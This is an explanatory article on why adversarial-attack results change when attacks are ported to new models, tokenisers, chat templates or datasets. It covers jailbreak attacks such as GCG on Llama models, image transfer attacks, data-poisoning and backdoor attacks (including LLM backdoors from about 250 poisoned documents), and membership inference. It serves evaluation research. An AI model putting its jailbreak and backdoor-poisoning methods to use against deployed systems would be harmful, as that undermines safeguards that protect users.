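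Some token sequences can never come out of that process. Suppose an attack chooses a token for "sun" followed by a token for "flower". If the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, has a single token for "sunflower", it will use that instead, and the model will receive different tokens from the ones the attack chose.

Earlier software tried to prevent this problem by converting each attack string's tokens to text and back, and rejecting the string if the tokens changed. But it checked each string by itself, so it missed merges at the string's edges, where it meets the user's request or the standard text around the message. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with twelve attacks, solves this by tokenising the whole conversation at once.

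Its developers tried the stricter check on 750,000 candidate strings from 3,000 runs of GCG. It rejected 56.4% of them, while nanoGCG, an existing implementation, rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks could not be produced by typing text.

Such a mistake can make an attack look stronger or weaker, depending on how the tester runs it. If the tester feeds tokens straight into the model, an impossible string can count as a success that no real attacker could achieve. If the tester converts the string to text first, its tokens change and it may stop working, so the attack looks weaker than a correct version would.

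*AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting this and related errors, including misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models. The weights, data and attack algorithm stayed the same. Its detailed example is GCG against Meta's Llama-2-7B on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. In this example, a request counts as broken once the string from any step has worked.

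The 28% is a maximum and reflects the combined effect of several corrections, so the tokenisation check may account for only a little of it. The comparison also comes from the toolbox's own developers.

### Chat templates and batches

A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that software wraps around each message so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. *AdversariaLLM* reports errors in some of the implementations that researchers download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some templates differed from the model developer's defaults, and others had wrong or missing end-of-turn markers. Wrong maximum-length settings also sometimes made the software cut long inputs inconsistently. Fang and colleagues suspected a similar difference in message formatting when their rebuilt ISA attack fell 16 points short.

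Some templates insert the current date, so two researchers who run identical code a week apart give the model slightly different inputs and may never notice.

Batching can also change a language model's answers. Researchers usually run many prompts at once to save time, and the software pads the shorter prompts to equal length. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each answer should match the one it gives when the prompt is run alone, apart from occasional rounding effects, but the answers often diverge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard function in Hugging Face's software reproduced the first 256 tokens of the single-prompt answer only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the replacement in *AdversariaLLM*.

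The improvement varies widely by model. The figures below give the average number of tokens before a batched answer differs from the single-prompt answer.

| Model | Standard function | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |

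*AdversariaLLM* reports an overall improvement by a factor of 2.12, but these figures average about 2.5, or about 1.7 without Zephyr. Results on Phi-3 mini got slightly worse.

These measurements are of wording, not of attack success. Changing the fiftieth word of a refusal will often still leave it a refusal. But a model usually begins to refuse or comply within its first few words, so a divergence after less than one token, as with Zephyr, or after seven or eight, as with Llama 3.1, could well change whether a judge counts the attack as successful. The errors might also cancel out over many prompts, leaving the average success rate almost unchanged even though many individual results were wrong.

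Some variation remains even with better code. *AdversariaLLM* warns that the same attack can give slightly different results on different hardware, even when researchers fix every random seed.

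## What has to change when an attack is moved to another model?

Even a correct implementation of an attack usually needs changes before it will run on a model it wasn't built for. Some changes adapt the attack without altering it, such as converting a limit to different units. Others replace part of the attack, which makes it a new attack even though it keeps the old name. The table divides an attack into six parts and sorts the changes to each part.

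| Part | Must change with the model | May change | Turns it into a different attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Nothing, unless the new target can't offer the same access | The units of the limit | More or less access, or another kind of limit |
| Objective (what the attack tries to raise or lower) | Class labels, and formulas that assume a certain number of classes | The wording of a desired reply | Another loss function |
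| Search procedure | Steps that need a layer the new model lacks | Batch size, order of calculation | Adding or dropping a random start, momentum or retries |
| Numerical settings | Values tied to the scale or size of the input | Step size and iterations, if the authors report them | A value that switches a component off |
| Model-specific interface | Image size, normalisation, tokeniser, chat template | Hardware, numerical precision | Inputs that the attacker in the threat model couldn't send |
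| Success criterion | The rule for success, if the new model's output has another form | The judge, if it scores every attack in the comparison | Nothing, but old and new success rates are no longer comparable |

If somebody runs BIM with a single full-sized step, for instance, the repetition is gone and only FGSM is left.

An attack that differs from the published version isn't necessarily a worse baseline, as the rebuilt SATA-MLM showed. But if the results table keeps the original name, readers will credit or blame the published method for the effects of the change.

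### Attacks as combinations of components

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) splits eight well-known attacks on classifiers into six interchangeable components. Three set the direction in which an attack moves the input: a loss function (four options), a weighting of the input's values by their influence on the model (two kinds, or none) and a norm (three options). The other three determine how the attack moves the input: an optimiser (four options), a random start (on or off) and a trick for keeping values in their valid range (on or off). This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

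Two well-known attacks may differ in only one component. PGD is BIM with a random start, so a port of PGD that leaves out the random start is BIM. The two versions of APGD in the study differ only in their loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the version using the difference of logits ratio needed a limit of 0.24 to push the model's accuracy below 1%, while the version using cross-entropy needed 0.29.

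They ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, covering images, network traffic, phishing websites and malware. As in AttackBench, they ranked each attack by how closely it followed the best result that any attack in the study achieved. The rankings depended heavily on the setting:

- **Norm.** An attack's rank under one norm was a poor guide to its rank under another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. A random start is one reason. It alters almost every value in the input, so under ℓ0, which counts altered values, it uses up most of the limit before the search begins.
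- **Dataset.** Under ℓ∞, the ranking on handwritten digits matched the ranking on pictures of clothing almost perfectly, and the two network-traffic datasets also matched each other. The ranking on CIFAR-10 matched none of the others under any norm.
- **Robustness of the model.** On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against a model trained to resist attacks.

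The last result is an unusually striking example, and ranks can exaggerate small differences. On the ordinary MNIST model, most ℓ2 attacks were similarly strong, so an attack could fall many places without becoming much weaker. The networks also varied between datasets, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the data and the model. Even so, an attack that was the strongest on its original model may be a weak baseline on a new one, and researchers who port only that attack could miss a stronger one.

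Sheatsley and colleagues also had to adapt some of the old components. The original CW attack searches for the best balance between keeping the change small and fooling the model. This search was too slow for their comparison of how much computation attacks need, so they fixed the balance at one value, guided by results in the CW paper. They also rewrote JSMA's rule for choosing which pixels to change, and report that their version was at least as effective as the original.

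Their change to the difference of logits ratio is a warning that even a necessary adaptation can break an attack. This loss divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. Some of their datasets have only two classes, and so no third score, so they used the second-largest instead. With two classes, the numerator and denominator are then equal for every correctly classified input, so the ratio stays at 1 and its gradient is zero. If their code follows this description, attacks that rely on this loss had no gradient to follow on two-class data, and poor results there are not evidence against the original loss.

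### Moving an image attack

Suppose researchers want to move an ℓ∞ attack from a CIFAR-10 model, which takes 32 × 32 images, to an ImageNet model that takes 224 × 224 images. The attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. This limit is for pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and other models use other scales.

| Scale of the input | The same limit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
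| 0 to 1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 32/255 ≈ 0.125 |

If researchers leave the limit at 0.031 when the new model uses a 0–255 pixel scale, the limit is 255 times too small, and the attack's changes vanish when the software saves the image in whole numbers. If they enter 8 on a 0–1 scale, the attack can change any pixel to any colour. They would probably notice the second mistake, because a success rate near 100% with ruined images looks wrong, but the first mistake just makes the model look robust.

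**Normalisation** causes a subtler version of the same error. Many models subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the difference between the original and altered images, but the division does. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the researchers apply a limit of 8/255 after normalisation, the limit in ordinary pixel values is only 2/255. Treating normalisation as the model's first layer is safer, because the attack then always works on ordinary pixel values.

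Some norm limits have to change with image resolution. The ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 images (150,528 compared with 3,072). An ℓ∞ limit can stay the same because it applies to each value separately. An ℓ2 limit has to be 7 times larger (the square root of 49) to allow the same average change per value. An ℓ0 limit has to be 49 times larger to cover the same share of the image.

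**Step size and number of iterations** have to fit the perturbation limit. One benchmark of attacks on ImageNet models uses a limit of 8/255, a step of 1/255 and 100 iterations, while another uses a limit of 16/255, a step of 1.6/255 and 10 iterations. Both combinations let a pixel reach the limit. But with a limit of 16/255, a step of 1/255 and 10 iterations, no pixel can change by more than 10/255, so the attack can't use the full perturbation the threat model allows.

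Some settings can't be converted for another model by arithmetic. CW's confidence setting, κ, sets the minimum gap between the model's raw scores for the wrong class and its nearest rival. Laboratory studies had found that a larger κ helps altered images fool other models. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* on commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, and found that it often didn't help. The gap between the probabilities computed from the raw scores better predicted whether an image would fool the services.

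Attacking these services also required a new success criterion. An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, while a commercial service returns several labels from a much larger set. Amazon's service labeled a handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which is sensible but doesn't include the correct label. It ranked "Sports" and "Sphere" above "Baseball" for a picture of a baseball. A tester using the old criterion would have counted both results as errors before any attack began.

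### The target's own preprocessing

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters images using a surrogate model and then tries them on target models they can't inspect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built TA-Bench, a benchmark with more than 30 such attacks. They used ten architectures as surrogates and 25 models as targets, and tested on 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly.

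Papers have often given altered images straight to the target model, or only resized them to fit, but a deployed model usually has its own preprocessing. The standard routine for ResNet-50, a popular image classifier, resizes a picture to 256 × 256 and keeps only the central 224 × 224. The crop removes 23% of the picture, including anything the attack changed there, and the resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

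When Li and colleagues restored each target model's preprocessing, the targets' average accuracy against one basic attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack's success rate therefore fell by about an eighth, from 13.8% to 12.2%.

Whether the attack should account for the preprocessing depends on the threat model. In TA-Bench, the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing. An attacker with full access to the target would know it and could calculate gradients through the resizing and cropping. Researchers who port a full-access attack but leave those steps out of the gradient would make the attack weaker than it needs to be.

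Some attacks can't be applied to some architectures. SGM relies on skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, and VGG-19 has none. PNA and SE focus on vision transformers, which split the picture into patches, and don't suit most convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50. TA-Bench leaves these combinations blank. This is better than inventing a substitute component, because the result would then be for an attack nobody had proposed.

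### Why a gain can vanish over a stronger optimiser

Many transfer attacks add one new idea to an existing optimiser, the part of the search procedure that turns gradients into changes to the image. Authors often tested their idea on a basic optimiser such as I-FGSM (also called BIM). Li and colleagues also tried a stronger one, which uses momentum to keep the search moving in a steady direction. At each step, it also adds noise to the image, drops patches of the change, and randomly resizes and shifts the image. The figures are the targets' average accuracy over all ten surrogates, so lower means a stronger attack.

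| Attack | With the basic optimiser | With the stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |

NAA targets the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. It improved on the basic optimiser by 19 points but did not improve on the stronger one. FIA, a similar attack, made the stronger optimiser 12 points worse.

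The likely explanation is that NAA and the stronger optimiser solve the same problem. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient so closely that it exploits quirks other models don't share. NAA avoids some of these quirks by targeting features that other models probably use too. The stronger optimiser also filters them out through random resizing, shifting and noise, because a change that depends on a quirk tends to stop working when the image is altered slightly. This leaves little for NAA to improve when the two are combined.

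A further test supports this account. Three other attacks (VT, IR and TAIG) average their gradients over several randomly altered copies of the image, and VT needs 20 backward passes per step. When Li and colleagues gave plain baselines the same kinds of random alteration and the same number of passes, the baselines did slightly better than the attacks. The averaging therefore probably accounted for most of the gains that the original authors had attributed to other ideas.

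SGM still helped with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, lowering the targets' accuracy from 35.70% to 31.97%. NAA's effect varied by surrogate, which its average doesn't show. It lowered the targets' accuracy with MLP-Mixer (46.60% to 41.28%) but raised it with ResNet-50 (35.70% to 38.04%).

Changing the optimiser alone lowered accuracy by 49 points, far more than any idea in the table did with the basic optimiser. A new attack that uses a modern optimiser will therefore beat almost any old attack that uses I-FGSM, even if its new idea adds nothing. A fair test of the idea uses the same optimiser for both attacks, although the old attack then differs from its published form.

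### What a 2026 review found

The problem remained three years later, when Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VMI-FGSM, which applies VT's averaging to a simple momentum attack, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it had lower averages, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. The reviewers see such cases as a sign that comparisons in the original papers were unfair.

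The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The review gives untargeted attacks ten iterations each, and VMI-FGSM calculates many gradients per iteration, so it probably used far more computation than some of the attacks it beat. An attack that loses to one needing much more computation may still be worth having. The best attack in the group, MEF, reached 77.5%, so the field has also made progress.

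Wang and colleagues name four practices that distort comparisons:

- **Comparing attacks of different kinds.** Attacks that transform the input image often outperform those that only refine the gradient. Some authors of the former used the latter as baselines, which made their own attacks look better. The two kinds can also work together, so beating one with the other doesn't make either redundant.
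- **Using different weights under the same model name.** The torchvision library, a common source of ready-made image models, updated its ResNet models with weights that are harder to attack.
- **Testing images that nobody could save.** Attack code works with fractions, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. With a step of 1.6, a pixel that moves up nine times and down once ends 12.8 units from where it started, and the file can only hold 12 or 13. Changes smaller than half a unit disappear if the software rounds to the nearest whole number.
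- **Leaving out the computing cost.** Many recent attacks get their strength from calculating gradients on many copies of each image.

The first and last concern the choice of baseline and the effort spent on it. The other two are porting errors, which are easy to miss because the program runs normally and the names in the paper look right.

### Moving a language-model attack

Attacks on language models have more parts that are specific to the target model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adapted eight published attacks to three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on 50 harmful requests. The paper lists the settings and helper models, and states that it wasn't trying to reproduce the original scores. Moving such an attack to another model involves at least five things.

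**The chat template** has to be the new model's own. It can include a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that vendors keep hidden from users, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Leaving the template out can raise or lower an attack's success rate. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), adding the template lowered the rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it on Qwen3-4B.

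**The tokeniser** also comes with the model. GCG searches for a string of a fixed number of tokens, 20 in the version that Nguyen and colleagues ran. The same text may be more or fewer tokens for another model, so a 20-token limit may allow a longer or shorter string. Software that converts badly between tokens and text may also test token sequences that nobody could produce by typing.

Some attacks try to make a **target response** more likely, often specifying only its opening words. Models begin their replies in different ways, and some write out their reasoning first, so an opening that suits one model may be very unlikely from another, even when that model complies. Rewording the target to suit the new model still counts as translating the attack, but replacing it with a judge's score gives the attack a different objective.

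Some attacks use a **helper model** to write or revise prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to paraphrase requests for one attack and Vicuna-13B to refine prompts for another. A helper that is weaker or stronger than the original one can make the attack look correspondingly less or more effective than it is.

In the rewriting attack, the target model itself rewrites the request and checks for refusals, so changing the target also changes the model that does these tasks. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests against Vicuna, 4% against Qwen3-8B and none against Llama 2. These differences depend on both how well each model resisted and how well it rewrote. Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without any attack, so part of the 64% isn't due to the attack.

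**Access to gradients** is the hardest to replace. GCG needs gradients, and a commercial chatbot usually returns only text. Researchers can optimize an adversarial string on an open surrogate model and send it to the chatbot, or search for one by trial and error, querying the chatbot repeatedly. Both options change the threat model. A low success rate for a transferred string is a fair measure of the transfer attack, but not of GCG with full access.

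Numerical settings can reverse a ranking here too. On Vicuna, rewriting led another attack, DeepInception, by 32 points when rewriting was allowed up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

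Testing an attack with only one set of instructions can also greatly underestimate it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one attack with three different sets. After three rounds of refinement, the best set succeeded on 69% of prompts against Mistral-7B. For 88% of prompts, at least one of the three did. A researcher who moves only the set that worked best on the old model may underestimate the attack on the new one. Using all three sets takes three times as many attempts, so a fair comparison gives the rival attack the same number.

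The success criterion had the largest effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% of the time when Qwen3-30B judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For Vicuna, they read the final replies chosen by one of their scoring models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The attack was the same in both cases, so if the judge also changes when an attack is moved to another model, the new success rate can't be compared with the published one.

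### Targets that have changed or disappeared

Sometimes the original experiment can't be repeated because the target model is no longer available. Companies withdraw old commercial models, and they can update a service without changing its name. Mao and colleagues noted that Amazon said its service continued to learn from new data, so two researchers who tested the same service a year apart may have attacked different models.

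Open models are safer, but the torchvision update shows that even an open model's name isn't enough to identify its weights. Suppose researchers build a defence on the new ResNet-50 weights but take the attack's success rate on an undefended ResNet-50 from an older paper. The new weights are more robust by themselves, so part of the improvement would have happened without the defence. Wang and colleagues recommend the library's default setting, which currently selects the updated weights but could select newer ones in future, so a paper also needs to record which version it used. Other researchers can usually still run an old version if the weights are open, but nobody outside the company can run an old version of a closed service.

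If the original model is no longer available, researchers lose the most useful check on a ported attack, which is to run it on that model. A low success rate on the company's current model could then mean a mistake in the code or an improvement in the model. Testing the old altered images or prompts doesn't settle which, because if they fail, the company may have blocked those particular examples while the method itself still works.

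Researchers can still run the old and new attacks against the current target during the same period. The comparison is not entirely even, because the new attack was developed against the current model, while the old attack's settings may come from a version that no longer exists. If the old attack also has a published result on an open model whose weights are still available, researchers can try to reproduce that result to test the code separately from the target.

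## What happens when the training data differ as well?

Researchers who move an attack to another model often move it to another dataset too. If the attack only alters the inputs to a trained model, the training data affect it only through that model. Other attacks change the training data or try to find out what they contain, so a new dataset changes the attack itself.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model makes mistakes. For example, an attacker might slightly alter some pictures of frogs so that a model trained on them labels one photograph of an airplane "frog", without altering the airplane photograph itself. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that makes the model react to a trigger, which the attacker adds to the input later. A vision system with a backdoor might fail to detect anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. In membership inference,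 the attacker doesn't change the data but tries to work out whether a record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, knowing that somebody's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

### Four poisoning attacks, changed one setting at a time

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran four attacks on image classifiers. Feature collision (FC) and convex polytope (CP) each target a single image. The clean-label backdoor (CLBD) and the hidden-trigger backdoor (HTBD) use a small patch as the trigger. All four attacks alter images but leave their labels correct. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated a test from each original paper on CIFAR-10, and the four tests had little in common.

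| | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 | narrow ResNet | AlexNet variant |
| Training on the altered data | whole pretrained model | last layer only | from scratch | last layer only |
| Altered images | 50 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| All training images | 50,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share altered | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Limit on the change per pixel | none | 25.5/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |

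The original papers also used few trials, such as 30 per experiment for FC and 10 on CIFAR-10 for HTBD. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly chosen images. They then changed one part of the recreated test at a time. The success rates are percentages.

| Test | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| ResNet-18 as the target model | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
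| Limit of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Standard modern training | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Model pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

"Standard modern training" here includes randomly flipping and cropping the training images. CP's figure in that test is 19% in the main text and 12% in the appendix, a steep drop either way.

FC had the highest success rate in the recreated tests (92%) and the lowest against ResNet-18 (4%). A researcher who tried it only on ResNet-18 might well suspect a bug, but its success in the original setting is good evidence that the code works and that the attack depends on its setting.

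In their shared benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the limit at 8/255 and fixed the patch size, the number of altered images and the random choice of targets. They also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. In one CIFAR-10 test, they pretrained a model on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, then trained its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them altered. When the attacker had full knowledge of the pretrained model, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time and the four older attacks between 5% and 33%. When they trained models from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them altered, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to 2% and Witches' Brew had the highest, at 26%.

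The attacks' ranking also changed between datasets. In the pretrained test, CP beat FC by 33% to 22% on CIFAR-10, but FC beat CP by 49% to 14% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 100 trials each, CP's 11-point lead could be chance, and the appendix gives lower figures for both attacks (24% and 16%). FC's 35-point lead is too large to be chance. But the TinyImageNet test also used VGG16 instead of ResNet-18, so the change of dataset may not have caused the reversal.

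### A fixed number or a fixed fraction?

Suppose an attack alters 500 of 50,000 training images, or 1%. If researchers move it to a dataset of 1,000,000 images, altering 500 changes only 0.05% of them, and keeping the share at 1% requires altering 10,000.

The threat model determines whether a fair comparison should fix the number or the fraction of training examples that the attacker controls. An attacker who can upload 500 pictures is still limited to 500 when the dataset grows, while one who controls one in every hundred data sources controls about 1% of the data at any size.

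Keeping the altered fraction of the data fixed is sometimes impossible, because many targeted attacks alter images from only one class. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of the data, so altering 1% of the dataset means altering a tenth of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an entire class is only 0.1% of the data, so the attacker can't reach 1%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of enlarging the training set while keeping the fraction at 1%. They otherwise ran each attack in its own recreated setting.

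| Success rate (%) | 5 of 500 images | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 46 | 63 | 78 |
| CP | 100 | 88 | 26 |
| CLBD | 6 | 10 | 92 |
| HTBD | 26 | 50 | 53 |

With 500 training images, CP appears to be the strongest attack and CLBD appears ineffective, but with 50,000, CLBD is the strongest and CP the weakest, even though the share of altered images is the same. In the shared benchmark setting, CP's success rate peaked at 33% with 2,500 images and fell to 4% with 50,000, while CLBD's never exceeded 5%. Altering the same fraction of images is therefore not enough to make two poisoning results comparable.

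Evidence from language models suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest when trained on its standard amount of data.

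Earlier work assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same average length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. A researcher who kept the percentage fixed when adapting this attack to a larger model would make the attack look far less practical than it is.

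Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, with clean data ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But they tested only a few simple backdoors and didn't check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors they tested.

Their result also may not hold for images. If only the number of altered images mattered, CP should have done at least as well with 500 as with 5, but it did much worse. Reporting both the number of altered examples and the size of the training set at least lets readers calculate either budget.

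### Which images does the attacker target?

Even with a fixed dataset and budget, a poisoning attack's success depends on its targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, on 100 CIFAR-10 airplane pictures. They altered 1% of the training data and tried to get each picture misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts per picture and class.

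The average success rate was 78.9%, but few attacks were close to it. In 58.7% of the 900 combinations, the attack succeeded every time, and in 17.4% it succeeded less than 40% of the time. Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. For certain target classes, the average success rate on these pictures fell to 47.3%, compared with 93.8% for pictures that the models often got wrong. Two papers that use different targets could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack, so a fair comparison between attacks uses the same targets for each.

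Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 45% for Witches' Brew on ResNet-18, also with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered. Xu and colleagues took their attacks from that benchmark, yet their average is 34 points higher. Xu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 200, and their experiment used only airplanes. Either difference might explain part of the gap, so sharing a benchmark doesn't guarantee the same result if users change its training recipe.

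The warning from 2020 seems to hold, but much of the field still tests on easy data. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. They re-ran a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments and concluded that results on easy datasets don't carry over to realistic ones. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that datasets and measures vary from study to study. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) did use a single protocol, but it was a small comparison that covered only MNIST, the similar Fashion-MNIST and simple models such as logistic regression.

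### Membership inference at low false-positive rates

The simplest membership attack, from Yeom and colleagues, uses the model's loss on a record, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. Models usually have a lower loss on records they trained on, so the attack labels a record a member when its loss is below a threshold. Papers commonly scored such attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing gets 50%.

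Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that accuracy is the wrong score. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty has exposed somebody, even if it guesses at random about everyone else and so has an accuracy barely above 50%. They therefore set each attack's threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate), then count the share of members it finds (the true-positive rate).

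The paper that proposes LiRA, a new attack, re-ran eight earlier attacks on the same models and data. The table shows five of the earlier attacks, each labelled with its inventors' names, and LiRA.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
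| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Among the older attacks, Long's has the lowest accuracy but finds the most members on CIFAR-10. Yeom's does well on accuracy mainly because it identifies non-members. It ranks the images with the lowest loss as the most likely members, but only 48% of the lowest 1% are members. Many images have a low loss because they are easy to classify.

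LiRA corrects for how easy each record is:

1. The attacker trains many surrogate models, which this literature calls shadow models, half of them with the record in the training data and half without it.
2. For each surrogate, the attacker takes the probability p that it assigns to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that saw the record and another to the rest.
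4. The attacker calculates the same value, c, for the target model and compares the height of the two curves there:

Λ = P(c | record in the training data) / P(c | record not in the training data)

A high ratio means that the record was probably in the training set.

The comparison gives some older attacks an advantage. For example, Carlini and colleagues let the surrogates' training data overlap with the target's when they run Shokri's attack, which makes it slightly stronger than the original. But one of the eight attacks, from Ye and colleagues, has no score at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because of both its method and the number of surrogates. With N surrogates, it can't aim for a rate below 1/N, which is about 0.4% for 256 surrogates.

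Small changes could also have made the baselines stronger. Adding the conversion in step 2 to Watson's attack raised the share of members found on CIFAR-10 from 1.3% to 4.7%. Adding it to Sablayrolles' attack raised the share slightly on CIFAR-10 (1.7% to 1.9%) but lowered it on CIFAR-100 (7.4% to 2.8%). A researcher who improves a baseline on one dataset therefore needs to check that the change also helps on another.

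### Overfitting, dataset size and surrogate data

A model is overfitted when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Membership attacks exploit this difference, so they look stronger against an overfitted model. Carlini and colleagues say that the models in earlier papers often had two to five times the error rates of their own.

The usual measure of overfitting, training accuracy minus test accuracy, doesn't fully predict how vulnerable a model is. Some of their CIFAR-10 models had identical gaps, yet one was 100 times as vulnerable as another at a low false-positive rate. Their CIFAR-10 models also generalised better than their ImageNet models but were easier to attack at low false-positive rates. Reporting the gap is useful, but matching it doesn't make two targets equally easy to attack.

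Dataset size probably matters too, because a single record tends to have more influence in a small training set and models trained on little data usually overfit more. Carlini and colleagues didn't vary size on its own, however. They trained most CIFAR-10 targets on 25,000 images and kept the other 25,000 as non-members. They also attacked publicly available models trained on all 50,000, and LiRA found about 5% of the members for one network, but the network and the training recipe were different too.

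Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with three arrangements of training data, all using pictures of the same ten classes for the target and surrogate models. The attack worked equally well whether the surrogates' data could overlap with the target's or were completely separate. But when the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the surrogates on ImageNet pictures, the attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates. Its average performance over all thresholds went up, which they couldn't explain. A researcher who applies LiRA to a private dataset and trains surrogates on public data could therefore report a stronger or weaker attack, depending on the metric.

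Recent re-evaluations dispute LiRA's strength. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested it on models trained to avoid overfitting, set the attack's thresholds without using the target's data, and assumed that at most 10% of the candidate records were members. LiRA was less effective than earlier work had suggested, and its positive predictions were less reliable.

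An attack's reliability depends strongly on the share of members among the records it tests. Suppose an attack is run on 100,000 records and, like LiRA on CIFAR-10, finds 8.4% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

| Members among the records | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4,200 | 50 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 840 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 99 | 46% |

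The true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every row, which makes them convenient for comparing attacks. But they don't show how far to trust a positive guess unless you also know what share of the examples are members.

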